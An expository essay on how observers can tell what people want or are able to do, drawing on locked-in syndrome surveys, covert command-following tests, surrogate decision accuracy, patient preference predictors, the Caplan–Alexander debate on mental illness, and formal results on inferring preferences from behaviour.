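In January 2008, Bruno, Bernheim and colleagues wrote to 168 members of a French patients' association for what was then the largest survey of locked-in people. *A survey on self-assessed well-being* (2011) reports that 91 replied and that 65 of them gave enough information to include. Respondents rated their lives on a scale from −5, the worst time they had ever had, to +5, the best time before they became locked in. Forty-seven gave a rating of 0 or more, which Bruno and colleagues counted as happy, and 18 gave a negative rating. The median was +3 in the happy group and −4 in the unhappy group.

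The scale makes it harder to attribute the good ratings to lowered standards, because these people had to compare their lives with the best they remembered. Someone asked only whether she is satisfied may answer "yes, considering the circumstances".

Their answers about death are harder to interpret. Only four of the 59 people (7%) who answered the question about euthanasia wanted it, though French law did not allow it, which may have affected their answers. Yet 58% did not want to be resuscitated if their heart stopped, including about half of those who called themselves happy. Bruno and colleagues think this complicates the respondents' claims to be happy. The two answers need not conflict, because someone can think their life is good and still prefer a quick death to surviving a cardiac arrest with further brain damage.

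The proportion who were happy could be anywhere from 28% (47 of 168), if the 103 members who didn't reply or left out too much were all unhappy, to 89% (150 of 168), if they were all happy. Bruno and colleagues expect that most of the biases made their respondents look happier than locked-in people in general. The least happy may not have replied, and those who replied but left out the ratings had more pain. Members of an association are likely to be in a stable condition and to have some social life. Each respondent also relied on a helper to record the answers, and may not have wanted to complain in front of the helper.

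Those who had been locked in longer were happier. They may have adapted, or unhappy patients may have died sooner and so dropped out of the sample. Following the same people over time reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. *Residual Cognitive Capacities in Patients With Cognitive Motor Dissociation* describes a study of 39 locked-in people who answered in 2007 and again in 2013. Nearly three-quarters reported a stable or improved quality of life, but the 39 did not include anyone who had died in between.

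People who can signal may still not make their wants known, so staff may have to ask. In the *French Survey on Pain Perception and Management in Patients with Locked-In Syndrome*, 25 of 51 respondents had pain, and most of those had not told the clinical staff. In *An observational study on quality of life and preferences to sustain life*, Kuzma-Kozakiewicz, Andersen and colleagues (2019) asked 19 people locked in by ALS directly about ventilation, feeding tubes and hastened death.

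### Following commands in a scanner

In 2006, Adrian Owen and colleagues reported on a young woman diagnosed as vegetative, meaning awake at times but with no sign of awareness. They scanned her with functional MRI, which tracks brain activity through changes in blood oxygen, while repeatedly asking her to imagine playing tennis for half a minute and then rest. In other periods they asked her to imagine walking through the rooms of her house. In healthy people, imagining tennis activates areas involved in planning movement, and imagining the house activates areas involved in finding one's way. Her brain responded to the two instructions much as theirs did.

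Martin Monti and colleagues used the same tasks with 54 patients in 2010. Five could do them, two with a diagnosis of vegetative state and three who were minimally conscious, meaning they showed inconsistent signs of awareness. One of the five used the tasks as a code, with tennis for one answer and the house for the other, to answer questions about his family, such as whether his father's name was Alexander. The researchers could read his replies to five of the six questions, and all five were correct, which would happen by guessing once in 32 attempts. For the sixth question, they saw no clear activity of either kind.

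In the largest study so far, *Cognitive Motor Dissociation in Disorders of Consciousness*, Bodien, Allanson and colleagues (2024) tested 353 adults at six centres with functional MRI, EEG (which records the brain's electrical activity through the scalp) or both. Of the 241 patients who followed no commands at the bedside, 60 (25%) followed them in the recordings. Some of the 241 had shown other signs of awareness, such as following an object with their eyes. Among the 140 who appeared to be in a coma or vegetative state, 28 (20%) followed commands in the recordings. Earlier meta-analyses, which Schnakers and colleagues cite, had put the rate at 14% to 17% for vegetative patients.

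These tests miss many people who are aware. Of another 112 patients who could follow commands at the bedside, only 43 (38%) did so in the recordings. The tasks require attention and memory for minutes at a time, and patients' alertness fluctuates. A negative result is therefore poor evidence that a person is unaware, and even poorer evidence that she wants nothing.

False positives are also possible. Among the patients without visible responses, 46% of those who had both tests responded on at least one, compared with 18% of those who had only MRI and 13% of those who had only EEG. A second test can detect awareness that the first one missed, but it also increases the risk of mistaking random variation for a response.

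In *False-Positive Calls of Reimplemented Published Analyses for Covert Command-Following on Electroencephalograms*, Gorenshtein, Adiniaev and colleagues (2026) measured how often EEG analyses wrongly indicate that a patient is following commands without visibly moving. They rebuilt ten published analyses and ran them on recordings of patients who had received no commands from the researchers, so every positive result was false. Seven analyses gave positive results for at most 7% of patients, but the other three did for between 14% and 23%.

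One of those three counts a patient as responding if a computer makes at least three correct guesses out of ten, where each guess has a one-in-eight chance of being right. If the guesses are independent, the probability of passing by luck is

1 − (7/8)¹⁰ − 10 × (1/8) × (7/8)⁹ − 45 × (1/8)² × (7/8)⁸ ≈ 0.12.

Repeating the test makes this much worse. When the researchers ran it on seven stretches of each of 639 patients' recordings, 14% of patients passed on the first stretch, but 63% passed on at least one. Another of the three, a method Goldfine and colleagues published in 2011, treated measurements taken during a single command as if they were independent. When Gorenshtein and colleagues corrected this, false positives in a new group of patients fell from about 23% to under 1%, and the method still detected 93% of the sessions in which stroke patients imagined movements.

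Bodien and colleagues cite Goldfine's paper among the methods used at their centres, so a few of their 60 patients may have been false positives. Gorenshtein and colleagues are careful not to claim this. Their versions of the methods may differ from the originals, and their figures are not error rates for patients who hear a command and don't follow it. The EEG problem does not affect the MRI results.

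### From an answer to a want

Imagining tennis when asked to seems to be an action, even though nobody can see it. But the editorial *Cogito ergo sum by MRI* (2010) repeats an argument by the neurologists Parashkev Nachev and Masud Husain that activity in a part of the brain isn't sufficient evidence of the behaviour that normally goes with it. Someone who isn't trying to do anything might show the same brain activity just from hearing the word "tennis".

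Monti's questions largely deal with this doubt, because the cue before each reply was the neutral word "answer". If the patient's brain showed the tennis pattern after one question and the house pattern after another, the cue couldn't explain the difference. He had to remember the code, work out the answer, start imagining the right scene and keep imagining it, which is more than a Weather Watcher can do. Döring and Eker, who count deliberately picturing a scene as an act, could treat the patient like any other agent, and so could most defenders of the action-based theory of desire. The EEG evidence is less specific because, as Gorenshtein and colleagues point out, a difference between imagining and resting may reflect general engagement with the task. Even then, the patient would be doing something, because he would be trying to do what he was asked.

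Answering a factual question shows very little about what a person wants. The patient's reply about his father's name was evidence that he understood language, remembered his family and was willing to cooperate. It may also show that he preferred answering to not answering, but it doesn't show whether he was in pain, wanted visitors or wanted to go on living.

The same code could carry answers to those questions, but the researchers would lose their main check. They could ask his family what his father was called, whereas no one else can confirm that he wants the radio off. They could ask again with the meanings of tennis and the house reversed, or ask whether he wants the radio on. Suppose each reply has a 90% chance of being read correctly and the errors are independent. Going by the majority of three replies is then right with a probability of

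0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 0.972.

An error rate of nearly 3% is good enough for a question about the radio, but harder to accept when the question is whether to withdraw treatment. Repeating the question doesn't help if the patient has misunderstood it each time.

If the code were reliable, though, it could reveal preferences that his choices never would. Five questions of the form "Would you rather have x than y?" are always enough to rank four outcomes if none are tied, whether or not anyone can provide those outcomes. A paralysed woman who would most like to be a surgeon could report that preference in the same way as one who would most like to be a teacher.

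### Documents and relatives

When a patient can't answer, doctors look for an advance statement, a record of what treatment she would accept or refuse if she lost the capacity to decide. It is her own testimony about outcomes she had in mind. But most people never write one, according to *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (2024), and those that exist often don't cover the situation that arises. Stated preferences also don't always reach the medical record. *End-of-life decision-making in very old critically ill patients* cites a study in which patients' expressed preferences agreed with their documented care orders only 30.2% of the time.

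If there is no statement from the patient, someone else, often a relative, usually has to decide. In many countries this surrogate is supposed to use substituted judgement instead of choosing what they would like or think best. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* (2026) separates the factual question in this standard, what the patient would decide in her present circumstances if she had the capacity, from the moral claim that the surrogate ought to make that decision.

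Researchers can test surrogates only on the factual question, and they must do so indirectly because nobody can find out what patients want while they are incapacitated (*How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*). They describe an imaginary illness to a healthy or at least competent person, ask what treatment she would want, and ask her surrogate to predict the answer. Shalowitz and colleagues (2006) reviewed 16 such studies, with 151 scenarios, 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates, and 19,526 paired responses. Surrogates predicted correctly 68% of the time, and those whom patients had chosen were no more accurate than those assigned by law.

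Even that figure may flatter them, because a surrogate can score well by knowing what most people want. In *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, a study of 200 pairs, one scenario offered a clot-dissolving drug after a stroke or no treatment. Surrogates predicted the patient's answer correctly in 192 cases, or 96%. But 195 of the 200 patients wanted the drug, so a stranger who said "yes" every time would have been right in 97.5%. The usual correction is a statistic called kappa, which is 0 for agreement at the level of chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Since 97.5% of the surrogates also said yes, chance agreement is 0.975² + 0.025² ≈ 0.951, and

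kappa = (0.960 − 0.951) / (1 − 0.951) ≈ 0.18.

Another scenario asked about joining a type of clinical trial, and patients were more evenly divided. Surrogates agreed with them about half the time, with a kappa of −0.02.

The evidence is mixed on whether it helps couples to discuss their wishes beforehand. Shalowitz and colleagues found no significant improvement. *I Wish I Knew* (2025) reports that discussion seems only to make surrogates less likely to say they don't know. But *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* lists a 1994 study of 50 pairs in which earlier discussion was associated with a 29% increase in accuracy, and a 1997 study in which surrogates did better after hearing the patient talk about her values with a member of the research team.

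Some surrogates may not be trying to predict the patient's choice. *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate* cites a study in which 78% of surrogates thought more about the patient's well-being than about her preferences. In *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults*, other people believed they should follow their partner's wishes but couldn't entirely put aside their own.

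### Predicting what a patient would say

If surrogates do little better than a stranger who knows what most people want, a computer with better data might outperform both. A *patient preference predictor* would use surveys of what treatment people say they would want in various situations to estimate what a particular patient would have said, given her age, sex and other characteristics. Critics object that this relies on the wrong kind of evidence. Even if most women of 70 would refuse a ventilator, a particular woman of 70 may not share their view, and if she would also refuse one, the majority's view is not her reason.

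*A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor* proposes training a large language model on material specific to the patient, such as her earlier treatment decisions, so that its predictions reflect her own values more closely. This answers the objection about using other people's data, but a model that imitates her well might still be wrong about a situation she never discussed. If she wrote a lot about gardening and nothing about ventilators, the model would have to extrapolate, much as her husband does.

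*Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* reports interviews with 26 people who had made decisions for patients as surrogates. Of these, 21 supported using predictors of what a patient would choose. The other five would not use one because they had decided by the patient's best interests, which made a prediction of the patient's choice irrelevant. Participants worried that hospitals would use predictors to deny expensive care, or that the predictions would be biased against minority groups. Many also thought the surrogate should decide how much weight to give the patient's preferences.

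*The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (2026) observes that often no treatment is medically superior, and the choice depends on how the patient would weigh the risks and benefits. That is a good reason to want predictions. But researchers would have to test a predictor's accuracy as they test a relative's, by comparing its predictions with what people say about imagined illnesses. A model that passed this test perfectly would predict what the patient would have said before the injury. If the injury has changed what she wants, the model could be as wrong as a husband who knew exactly what she would have said.

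### Preferences from before the injury

Many people are sure they could not bear to become severely disabled. *End-of-life decision-making in very old critically ill patients* cites a study in which most of the seriously ill patients rated incontinence, dependence on a breathing or feeding tube, and needing care from others as equal to or worse than death. Nearly all locked-in people depend on others for daily care, yet most of Bruno's respondents called themselves happy. *Understanding the Psychological Well-being of Patients With Locked-in Syndrome* (Yoshiki, Morimoto and Urayama, 2023) reports that relatives and caregivers also tend to assume these patients' lives are worse than the patients themselves say.

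Suppose a woman writes that she would rather die than live without being able to move or speak, and a stroke then leaves her locked in. Five years later she signals with her eyes that she wants treatment for pneumonia. Her mind is intact and she is competent to decide, so doctors should follow what she says now instead of the earlier statement, which she wrote for a time when she couldn't answer.

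Deciding what to do is harder if she asks to die two months after the stroke. Bruno and colleagues suggest telling her that she has a good chance of becoming happy again, and waiting until her well-being has settled, which may take up to a year. The information is clearly worth giving, but the delay is more controversial because it sets aside the preference she has now for one she may never form. All of Bruno's respondents had been locked in for more than a year, and 18 of the 65 were still unhappy.

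If she is covertly aware, she may have changed her mind without being able to tell anyone. The survey gives only slight reason to suspect this, because her brain injury may be more extensive than a locked-in person's and she has had no way to talk to anyone since it happened. Evidence that many paralysed people are not miserable counts against following her statement if she refused treatment because she expected to be miserable, but not if she thought such dependence would be undignified however contented she became. If the statement lists only treatments, doctors can't tell from it which reason she had, so those who find signs of awareness have a strong reason to try asking her before they act on it.

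A patient who really has no awareness can't have changed her mind, so no newer view competes with her earlier statement. It is less clear whether she still has the preference. People keep their standing desires while asleep, but they also keep the dispositions that make those desires theirs, and they usually wake up. If the patient's injury has destroyed whatever disposed her to refuse treatment, on a dispositional theory she no longer wants to refuse it. Her family can still honour what she wanted, as executors carry out the will of someone who has died.

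## When nothing is done, can an observer tell unwilling from unable?

We know that a locked-in patient stays in bed because she can't move. In ordinary life the reason for inaction is often harder to see. A man who never speaks at meetings may have nothing to say, or he may be too frightened to speak. To find out which, we can ask what would have to change for him to speak.

### Means and reasons

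Suppose someone doesn't do something. We could give her the means to do it, such as a tool, a lesson, money or an operation on her hands. Or we could give her a reason to do it, such as an argument or a reward. If the means alone would lead her to act, she was willing but unable. If the reason alone would be enough, she was able but unwilling. If she would need both, she was neither able nor willing.

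A man who has never studied Portuguese can't make a speech in it this afternoon, even for £10,000. If he longs to talk to his wife's family in Lisbon, free lessons may be all he needs, but if he has no interest in the language, he lacks both the means and a reason to speak it. Whether he is unable or merely unwilling also depends on how long he has. If he were offered the £10,000 for a speech in a year's time, he might pay for lessons himself, so if he never made that speech, he may merely have been unwilling.

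Someone who doesn't do a forbidden act is usually unwilling rather than unable. Suppose a woman doesn't swim in the reservoir near her house because there is a £200 fine. She could swim and pay the fine, and she would if somebody offered her £500, so by this test she is able but unwilling. A fence too high for her to climb would make her unable. Economists often treat laws as constraints too, which does no harm in most models.

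Fear is an awkward case for this test. A woman has climbed to the top of a ten-metre diving board, wants to jump, and can't make herself do it. Her legs work and she knows how to jump. If no reward or threat, however large, would make her jump, she counts as unable. If £1,000 would, she counts as able but unwilling, although she would say she had wanted to jump all along.

The test has two other weaknesses. We have to decide which changes to consider, since a large enough change would get almost anyone to do almost anything. Treating ability as a matter of degree is more natural, so that a woman who needs a £50 textbook is closer to being a surgeon than one who needs new hands. The test can also become circular, if "able to do it" means "would do it if you wanted to" and "want to do it" means "would do it if you were able". Neither definition helps anyone who doesn't already understand one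 of the two words.

### Unusual preferences and the gun to the head

In *The Economics of Szasz* (2006), the economist Bryan Caplan uses a test of this kind to argue that much of what psychiatrists call mental illness consists of unusual preferences. He builds on the work of Thomas Szasz, a psychiatrist who called mental illness a myth. Szasz agreed that people behave strangely and have trouble coping with life, but thought a diagnosis was a moral judgement in medical language.

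Caplan translates this into the economics of consumer choice, which explains what people do by their preferences and their constraints. A physical illness tightens a constraint. Someone who walks at four miles an hour could in theory cover 96 miles in a day. With flu she may manage only two miles an hour, which halves the maximum, and if she is very ill she will collapse after a mile or two. Caplan argues that alcoholism is an unusually strong taste for alcohol compared with other goods, including career and family, and doesn't shrink the set of things a person can do. He similarly describes attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) as a strong dislike of work and a strong taste for variety.

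Caplan admits that some cases are hard to classify. He has some control over his heartbeat, for instance, but couldn't slow it to ten beats a minute. For such cases he proposes checking whether incentives alone can change what a person does, which he calls the "Gun-to-the-Head Test". If a gun would make an alcoholic stop drinking, he was able to stop before anyone pointed it at him. If even a gun makes no difference, Caplan thinks he is very probably unable to stop. A gun won't make a paralysed man walk or restore the memory of someone with Alzheimer's disease.

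Caplan argues that people diagnosed with addiction respond to much milder incentives than a gun. He cites studies that normally find demand for hard drugs to be quite sensitive to price. He also cites research on contingency management, in which clinics reward people for staying off alcohol or drugs, and reports that a high percentage of heavy users will stop abruptly for a moderate reward.

Suppose a clinic pays 100 heavy drinkers to stay sober for a month, and 40 of them do, when only 10 would have done so without the money. At least 30 people who would otherwise have drunk were therefore able to stay sober for a month. But we learn little about the 60 who went on drinking, who may have been unable to stop or may have wanted a larger payment. Similarly, a man who cuts down from ten drinks a day to seven when the price doubles has shown that he can manage on seven, which is not evidence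 that he can manage on none.

How long the effort must last also matters. A drinker who puts down his glass when he sees a gun hasn't shown that he can stay sober for years, just as most people could stay awake tonight at gunpoint but nobody could stay awake for a month. A clinic that pays people for abstinence also has to test them often, and the regular visits may help them stop, in which case the clinic has given them the means to stop as well as a reason.

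### Itches, migraines and drink

In *Contra Caplan on Mental Illness* (2015), the psychiatrist Scott Alexander objects that Caplan's distinction between preferences and constraints fails for ordinary physical illness. He compares two people. Alice has depression and ADHD, often calls in sick because she has no energy, and spends her evenings in bed. Bob is an executive who normally works 14-hour days and trains for marathons, but this week he has the flu and behaves exactly as Alice does. Both would like to work hard and stay active. Yet Caplan attributes Alice's behaviour to her preferences and Bob's to a constraint, and Alexander suspects that Caplan is relying on assumptions about the causes.

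Lack of sleep raises the same difficulty. A man who has slept for only an hour works badly and hurries home for a nap. We could say that he lacks a resource, or that he now cares less about work and more about napping. Alexander points out that even under the second description, it would be odd to congratulate him on doing what he prefers, because he thinks he has a problem, and the cure is more sleep.

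In *Scott Alexander on Mental Illness*, Caplan answers that flu changes both abilities and desires. When he is ill, he can't lift as much weight as usual and doesn't feel like lifting. Cases that are hard to classify don't trouble him because he thinks they are few. He also thinks the two categories cover everything, since anyone who does something either wanted to do it or had to. He adds that people have a motive for describing a preference as a constraint. Someone who turns down an invitation says "I can't come to your party" because "I don't want to come" would be rude.

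Alexander found the point about weights irrelevant, because people who complain of flu aren't complaining about how much they can lift. In a further reply, *Contra Contra Contra Caplan On Psych*, Alexander (2020) gives examples in which only the person's urges seem to change. Shingles sometimes causes terrible itching with no visible rash. Alexander once had this and scratched constantly, but he would have sat on his hands if somebody had threatened to shoot him. By the gun test, this kind of shingles is only a new preference for scratching, a cough would be a preference for coughing, and a migraine would be a preference for lying in a dark room and groaning. Caplan could reply that a person with a migraine can't help feeling pain, even at gunpoint. But an anxious person can't help feeling anxious either, so anxiety would then count as a constraint too.

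This is a good objection to using the test to decide what counts as an illness. It is a weaker objection to the narrower claim that someone who stops scratching at gunpoint was able to stop.

The test can also support Alexander's side. Some people with schizophrenia have formal thought disorder, which makes them wander from one topic to another or link words by their sound. Alexander has asked such patients to speak normally and told them that a coherent sentence would make him more likely to let them leave hospital. As far as he can tell, they couldn't do it. These trials were informal and the incentive was much weaker than a gun, but by Caplan's standard, the patients' failure to speak clearly when they had good reason to is some evidence of a constraint.

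Delusions are harder to judge, because an incentive can change what people say without changing what they believe. Alexander is sure that Greenland is in the northern hemisphere, but he would deny it to avoid a painful treatment. Caplan replies with the example of the mathematician John Nash, who thought he was a godlike figure but behaved moderately enough to stay out of hospital. Caplan argues that if Nash had been unable to believe anything else, he would have expected to free himself whenever he liked and would have seen no need to deceive a psychiatrist. This assumes that Nash's beliefs were consistent with one another, which is questionable for someone with delusions.

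### Wanting to want something else

Alexander proposes dividing preferences into goals, which a person endorses, and urges, which she would rather not have. Caplan had already accepted that people can have preferences about their preferences, and that most depressed people would prefer not to have their depressive ones. Alexander thinks that calling both goals and urges "preferences" hides the conflict between them.

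He illustrates the conflict with a simple model, based on research on lampreys, in which parts of the brain generate rival plans and another part carries out the strongest. He doesn't claim the model is exactly true of people. In one example, Alice has looked forward to her child's wedding for years (strength 100), but a migraine makes leaving her room seem unbearable (strength 200). She stays at home and is miserable about missing it. If someone threatened to shoot her unless she went, her fear of death (strength 9,999) would get her there.

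In another example, a man wants to stay sober and look after his family but also has a strong urge to drink. The table shows Alexander's numbers as the man's circumstances change.

| What happens | Staying sober | Drinking | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 100 | 200 | Drinks |
| He takes naltrexone, a drug that weakens the urge | 100 | 180 | Drinks |
| He makes new friends at Alcoholics Anonymous | 120 | 180 | Drinks |
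| He sees a therapist, and his boss threatens to fire him | 150 | 180 | Drinks |
| He deposits $20,000 that he loses if he drinks, and reads a book on self-control | 190 | 180 | Stays sober |
| A friend dies, and he stops going to meetings | 170 | 200 | Drinks |

At the start, any extra incentive above 100 would have kept him sober. A threat worth 9,999 would also have worked, but an observer couldn't use it to tell this man from one whose urge has a strength of 5,000. To measure how far an urge outweighs a goal, an observer should therefore look for the smallest incentive that changes what the person does. If heavy users stop for a moderate incentive, as Caplan says, the gap between urge and goal is often small. That supports his view that they are able to stop, but it also means that modest treatment could be enough to get them to stop.

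Alexander writes that a person with a bad enough itch never had a chance of resisting it. But in his model the strongest plan always wins, so a woman who would rather teach than be a clerk never had a chance of becoming a clerk either. Strength alone therefore can't distinguish inability from unwillingness. Alice wishes her urge to stay at home would go away, which distinguishes her from a mother who skips the wedding to read a novel.

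In philosophers' terms, the man in the table has a first-order desire to drink and a second-order desire to be rid of it. This makes "he could stop if he wanted to" ambiguous. It is true if "wanted to" means that his desire to stay sober was stronger than his desire to drink, but false if it means that he wished not to have the desire to drink, because he already wishes that and drinks anyway. Caplan and Alexander can both be right about him, since he is able to stop in the first sense and unable in the second.

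Caplan doubts that such wishes are always sincere, since expressing regret is a good way to avoid blame. But someone who backed such a wish by handing over $20,000 that they would lose if they drank would be hard to dismiss as making excuses. Caplan answers that if this kind of inner conflict mattered much, stickK.com, a website where people make such commitments, would be a giant company. That is weak evidence, because people can also seek help from a doctor or a support group. Alexander estimates that about 95% of psychiatric outpatients are there by choice. He also describes a man with schizophrenia who was furious at being in hospital, improved on medication, thanked him and, as far as Alexander knows, kept taking the medication after he left.

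None of this applies to the drinker who only wants people to leave him alone. His first-order and second-order desires agree, and Caplan's description fits him well. Alexander suspects, though, that many such drinkers would accept help if it offered something that worked as well as alcohol.

A conflict between desires doesn't show that someone is ill either. Caplan asks whether a gay teenager who would take a pill to change his sexuality is therefore sick. Alexander agrees that unwelcome urges can't define disease, because a person of normal weight who wants to be extremely thin has an unwelcome urge to eat. Alexander had also written that a classification of mental disorders free of politics was somewhere between undesirable and impossible, but in *Sure, Whatever, Let's Try Another Contra Caplan On Mental Illness* he denies that this meant he had come round to Caplan's view. His position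 is consistent, because what we choose to call an illness is a separate question from whether a person could have acted otherwise.

### One pattern of behaviour, three sets of wants

Caplan and Alexander could agree about everything a drinker does, and everything he would do at gunpoint, and still disagree about what he wants. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that such disagreements can arise about any behaviour. They were interested in inverse reinforcement learning, in which software learns what people want by watching them.

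They describe a person with two components. The reward function R says how good each action is for her in each situation, and the planner p turns a reward function into a policy, a rule for what to do in every situation. If π is her policy, a planner and a reward function are compatible with it when

p(R) = π.

The observer is assumed to know the agent's whole policy already, and so can predict everything the agent will do. The remaining task is to split that policy correctly into a planner and a reward function.

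The would-be surgeon's policy is to take the best job open to her, in the order surgeon, teacher, clerk, driver. At least three descriptions fit this policy.

| Planner | Surgeon | Teacher | Clerk | Driver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the job with the highest reward | 100 | 70 | 50 | 30 |
| Takes the job with the lowest reward | −100 | −70 | −50 | −30 |
| Follows a fixed list and ignores rewards | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

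In every row, she teaches now and would become a surgeon if that job reopened. Offering her the post is a good test only if we assume that she takes what she likes, and the same goes for tests that use money or guns. When a man jumps for £1,000, we assume that he likes money and doesn't just jump whenever he hears the words "a thousand pounds", so we conclude that he was able to jump.

The perverse planner in the second row resembles Rubinstein and Salant's man who always does whatever makes him least happy. Armstrong and Mindermann show that there is nothing special about him. For any planner p, they define its opposite −p by

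−p(R) = p(−R).

Suppose a planner p turns a reward function R into a policy p(R), and define the reversed planner −p by (−p)(R) = p(−R). Then (−p)(−R) = p(R), so reversing both the planner and the reward function leaves the behaviour unchanged. More generally, any reward function is compatible with any policy, because some planner produces that policy whatever the rewards are.

An assistant that knows only the policy can therefore do badly. Suppose it has to apply for one of two jobs on a woman's behalf, one worth 1 to her and the other −1, and it doesn't know which is which. If it picks the wrong one, she loses 2 compared with the best choice. If it tosses a coin, she loses 1 on average, and no other method guarantees a smaller average loss. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a general result of this form, by which, whatever the assistant does, some reward function consistent with the evidence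 makes its loss at least half the largest possible loss.

### Why the simplest description may be wrong

When theories fit the evidence equally well, scientists usually prefer the simplest. One might naturally hope that "she likes teaching and picks what she likes" is simpler than "she hates teaching and picks what she hates".

Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a description by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Reversing both the planner and the reward function adds only a couple of minus signs to the program, so the resulting perverse description is about as simple as the sensible one.

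The other problem is that some absurd descriptions are nearly as simple as possible. Applying a planner to a compatible reward function produces the policy, so a compatible pair can't be much simpler than the policy itself. Suppose the shortest program for a woman's policy is a million bits long. A planner that ignores rewards and follows the policy needs only a few more bits, so it is close to the minimum. The same is true of a description on which she never makes a mistake, where the planner always takes the largest immediate reward and the reward function gives 1 for whatever she does and 0 for everything else.

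A sensible description has to say where she does make mistakes. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A proper description of such a person would have to say how far the number had distorted each price, and why the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. The policy records only what she pays, so it doesn't contain this information. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a sensible description is probably more complex than the absurd ones. They argue for this part but don't prove it, since a proof would need an exact definition of "sensible". The results about simplicity also assume a reasonable programming language, because somebody could invent one in which the right answer was a single symbol.

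Yet people judge each other's wants all the time and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that we share normative assumptions, their term for beliefs about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. We can't learn these from behaviour alone. Assuming that people always choose what is best for them would rule out the perverse planner, but it would also treat every mistake as a preference. Armstrong and Mindermann warn that failing to reach an achievable goal doesn't show that a person wanted to fail.

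Caplan describes the drinker as valuing drinking at 200 and sobriety at 100, and taking the better option. Alexander describes him as valuing sobriety at 100 and drinking at nothing, but with a planner that adds 200 to drinking before it compares them. Both descriptions imply that he drinks today and would stop if somebody pointed a gun at him. Which description is right depends on what we assume a want is. Caplan is right if a person's wants are whatever moves him, and Alexander is right if they are only what he would endorse on reflection.

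### Inferring a constraint from what people avoid

An observer who assumes both a planner and the rewards, rather than inferring the rewards, can work out what the person is unable or forbidden to do. Machine learning researchers call this inverse constrained reinforcement learning. The observer looks for good options that the person never takes, and asks whether her behaviour would be much less surprising if those options were closed to her.

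Suppose a woman walks to the station every day and cares only about how long it takes. She could cross a field in 5 minutes, follow the road in 10 or go round a lake in 15. People don't always choose the fastest route, so let the probability of each open route be proportional to e^(−t/5), where t is the time in minutes. If all three are open, she takes the road with probability

e^(−2) / (e^(−1) + e^(−2) + e^(−3)) ≈ 0.24.

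An observer sees her take the road ten times out of ten.

| Closed routes | Chance of the road on one walk | Chance of the road on all ten |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.24 | 0.0000008 |
| Field | 0.73 | 0.04 |
| Field and lake | 1 | 1 |

Assuming that the field is closed to her makes her behaviour more than 50,000 times as likely, so the observer has good reason to think that something is keeping her out of it. Assuming that the lake path is closed as well makes her behaviour only about another 23 times as likely. Treating a route she never takes as closed always makes her behaviour more likely, so the observer needs a rule against adding constraints too freely. He might require each new constraint to make her behaviour at least 100 times as likely. He would then treat the field as closed and the lake path as open.

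The result depends entirely on what the observer assumes she cares about. If she is afraid of the cows in the field and would rather walk another half hour than meet them, the same ten walks are unsurprising even with every route open. Similarly, an observer who assumes that the teacher ranks surgery first will infer that surgery is closed to her, while one who assumes that she ranks it last will see no need to infer a constraint.

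More varied evidence can help. If people on their way to a dozen different places all avoid the field, a fence is a better explanation than a dozen separate dislikes. The observer could also leave £500 in the middle of the field. If she fetches it, she was able to cross, and if she leaves it, she is probably unable to. This is Caplan's test with money in place of the gun, and it has the same limitations.

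### Measuring how well a goal explains behaviour

Another approach is to measure how much a supposed goal helps predict what someone does. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024), MacDermott, Fox and colleagues base such a measure on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we are justified in attributing goals to a system when doing so helps us predict it.

Their example is a mouse with a piece of cheese on its left or its right. Suppose it goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. For every level of success the mouse could achieve, MacDermott and colleagues consider the most random behaviour that achieves it. They then pick whichever of these best predicts the mouse and compare it with guessing at random. For a single decision between n actions, the score is

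the average of log q − log(1/n),

where q is the probability that the best prediction gave to the action the mouse took. Here the best prediction is that it goes towards the cheese with probability 0.8, so the score (using natural logarithms) is

0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2 − log 0.5 ≈ −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19.

A mouse that always went towards the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two actions, and one that moved at random would score 0.

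A mouse that always ran away from the cheese would also score 0.69, because its behaviour is just as predictable. This is another form of Armstrong and Mindermann's reversed reward function. MacDermott and colleagues mention that one could give a negative score to behaviour that does worse than chance. That would be a sensible convention, but it rests on the assumption that the mouse isn't trying to get cheese and failing every time.

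Reaching an easy goal is weaker evidence of aiming at it than reaching a hard one. MacDermott and colleagues tested this on a small grid with a cliff along one edge. When they enlarged the target from one square to four, the score for the best possible behaviour fell from 37.8 to 18.9. When they replaced the official goal with the one that best explained the behaviour, the score stayed between about 32 and 35. This was because the agent kept heading for the nearest squares, which a narrower goal described better.

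If the agent can't influence a goal, the score is always 0, because all its possible behaviours achieve the goal equally well and the goal doesn't help predict which one it will choose. Suppose the would-be surgeon's goal is worth 1 if she becomes a surgeon and 0 otherwise. None of the three jobs open to her affects this value, so her score is 0 however much she longs to operate. MacDermott and colleagues present the score as a measure of evidence, and point out that a lack of evidence doesn't necessarily mean that the agent lacks the goal. Her score reflects only the jobs she could choose from, so it doesn't show that she didn't want to be a surgeon.

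*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents roughly as systems that would change their behaviour if their actions influenced the world in a different way. A rock that happens to fit a pipe is very good at blocking the water, but it wouldn't adapt if the pipe were wider, so it isn't an agent. A thermostat wouldn't adapt either if somebody replaced the heater with a cooler. Its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the cooler, so the paper counts the thermostat together with the process that created it as an agent, but not the thermostat alone.

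Their mouse lives on ice. It goes the way it chooses with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips in the opposite direction, and the cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. Its chance of reaching the cheese if it chooses right is

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7,

and if it chooses left it is 0.3. If an experimenter moves the cheese so that it is usually on the left, or makes the ice so slippery that the mouse usually goes the wrong way, left becomes the better choice. A mouse that switches to the left in both cases is evidently trying to get the cheese. One that goes right whatever happens may only have a habit of turning right.

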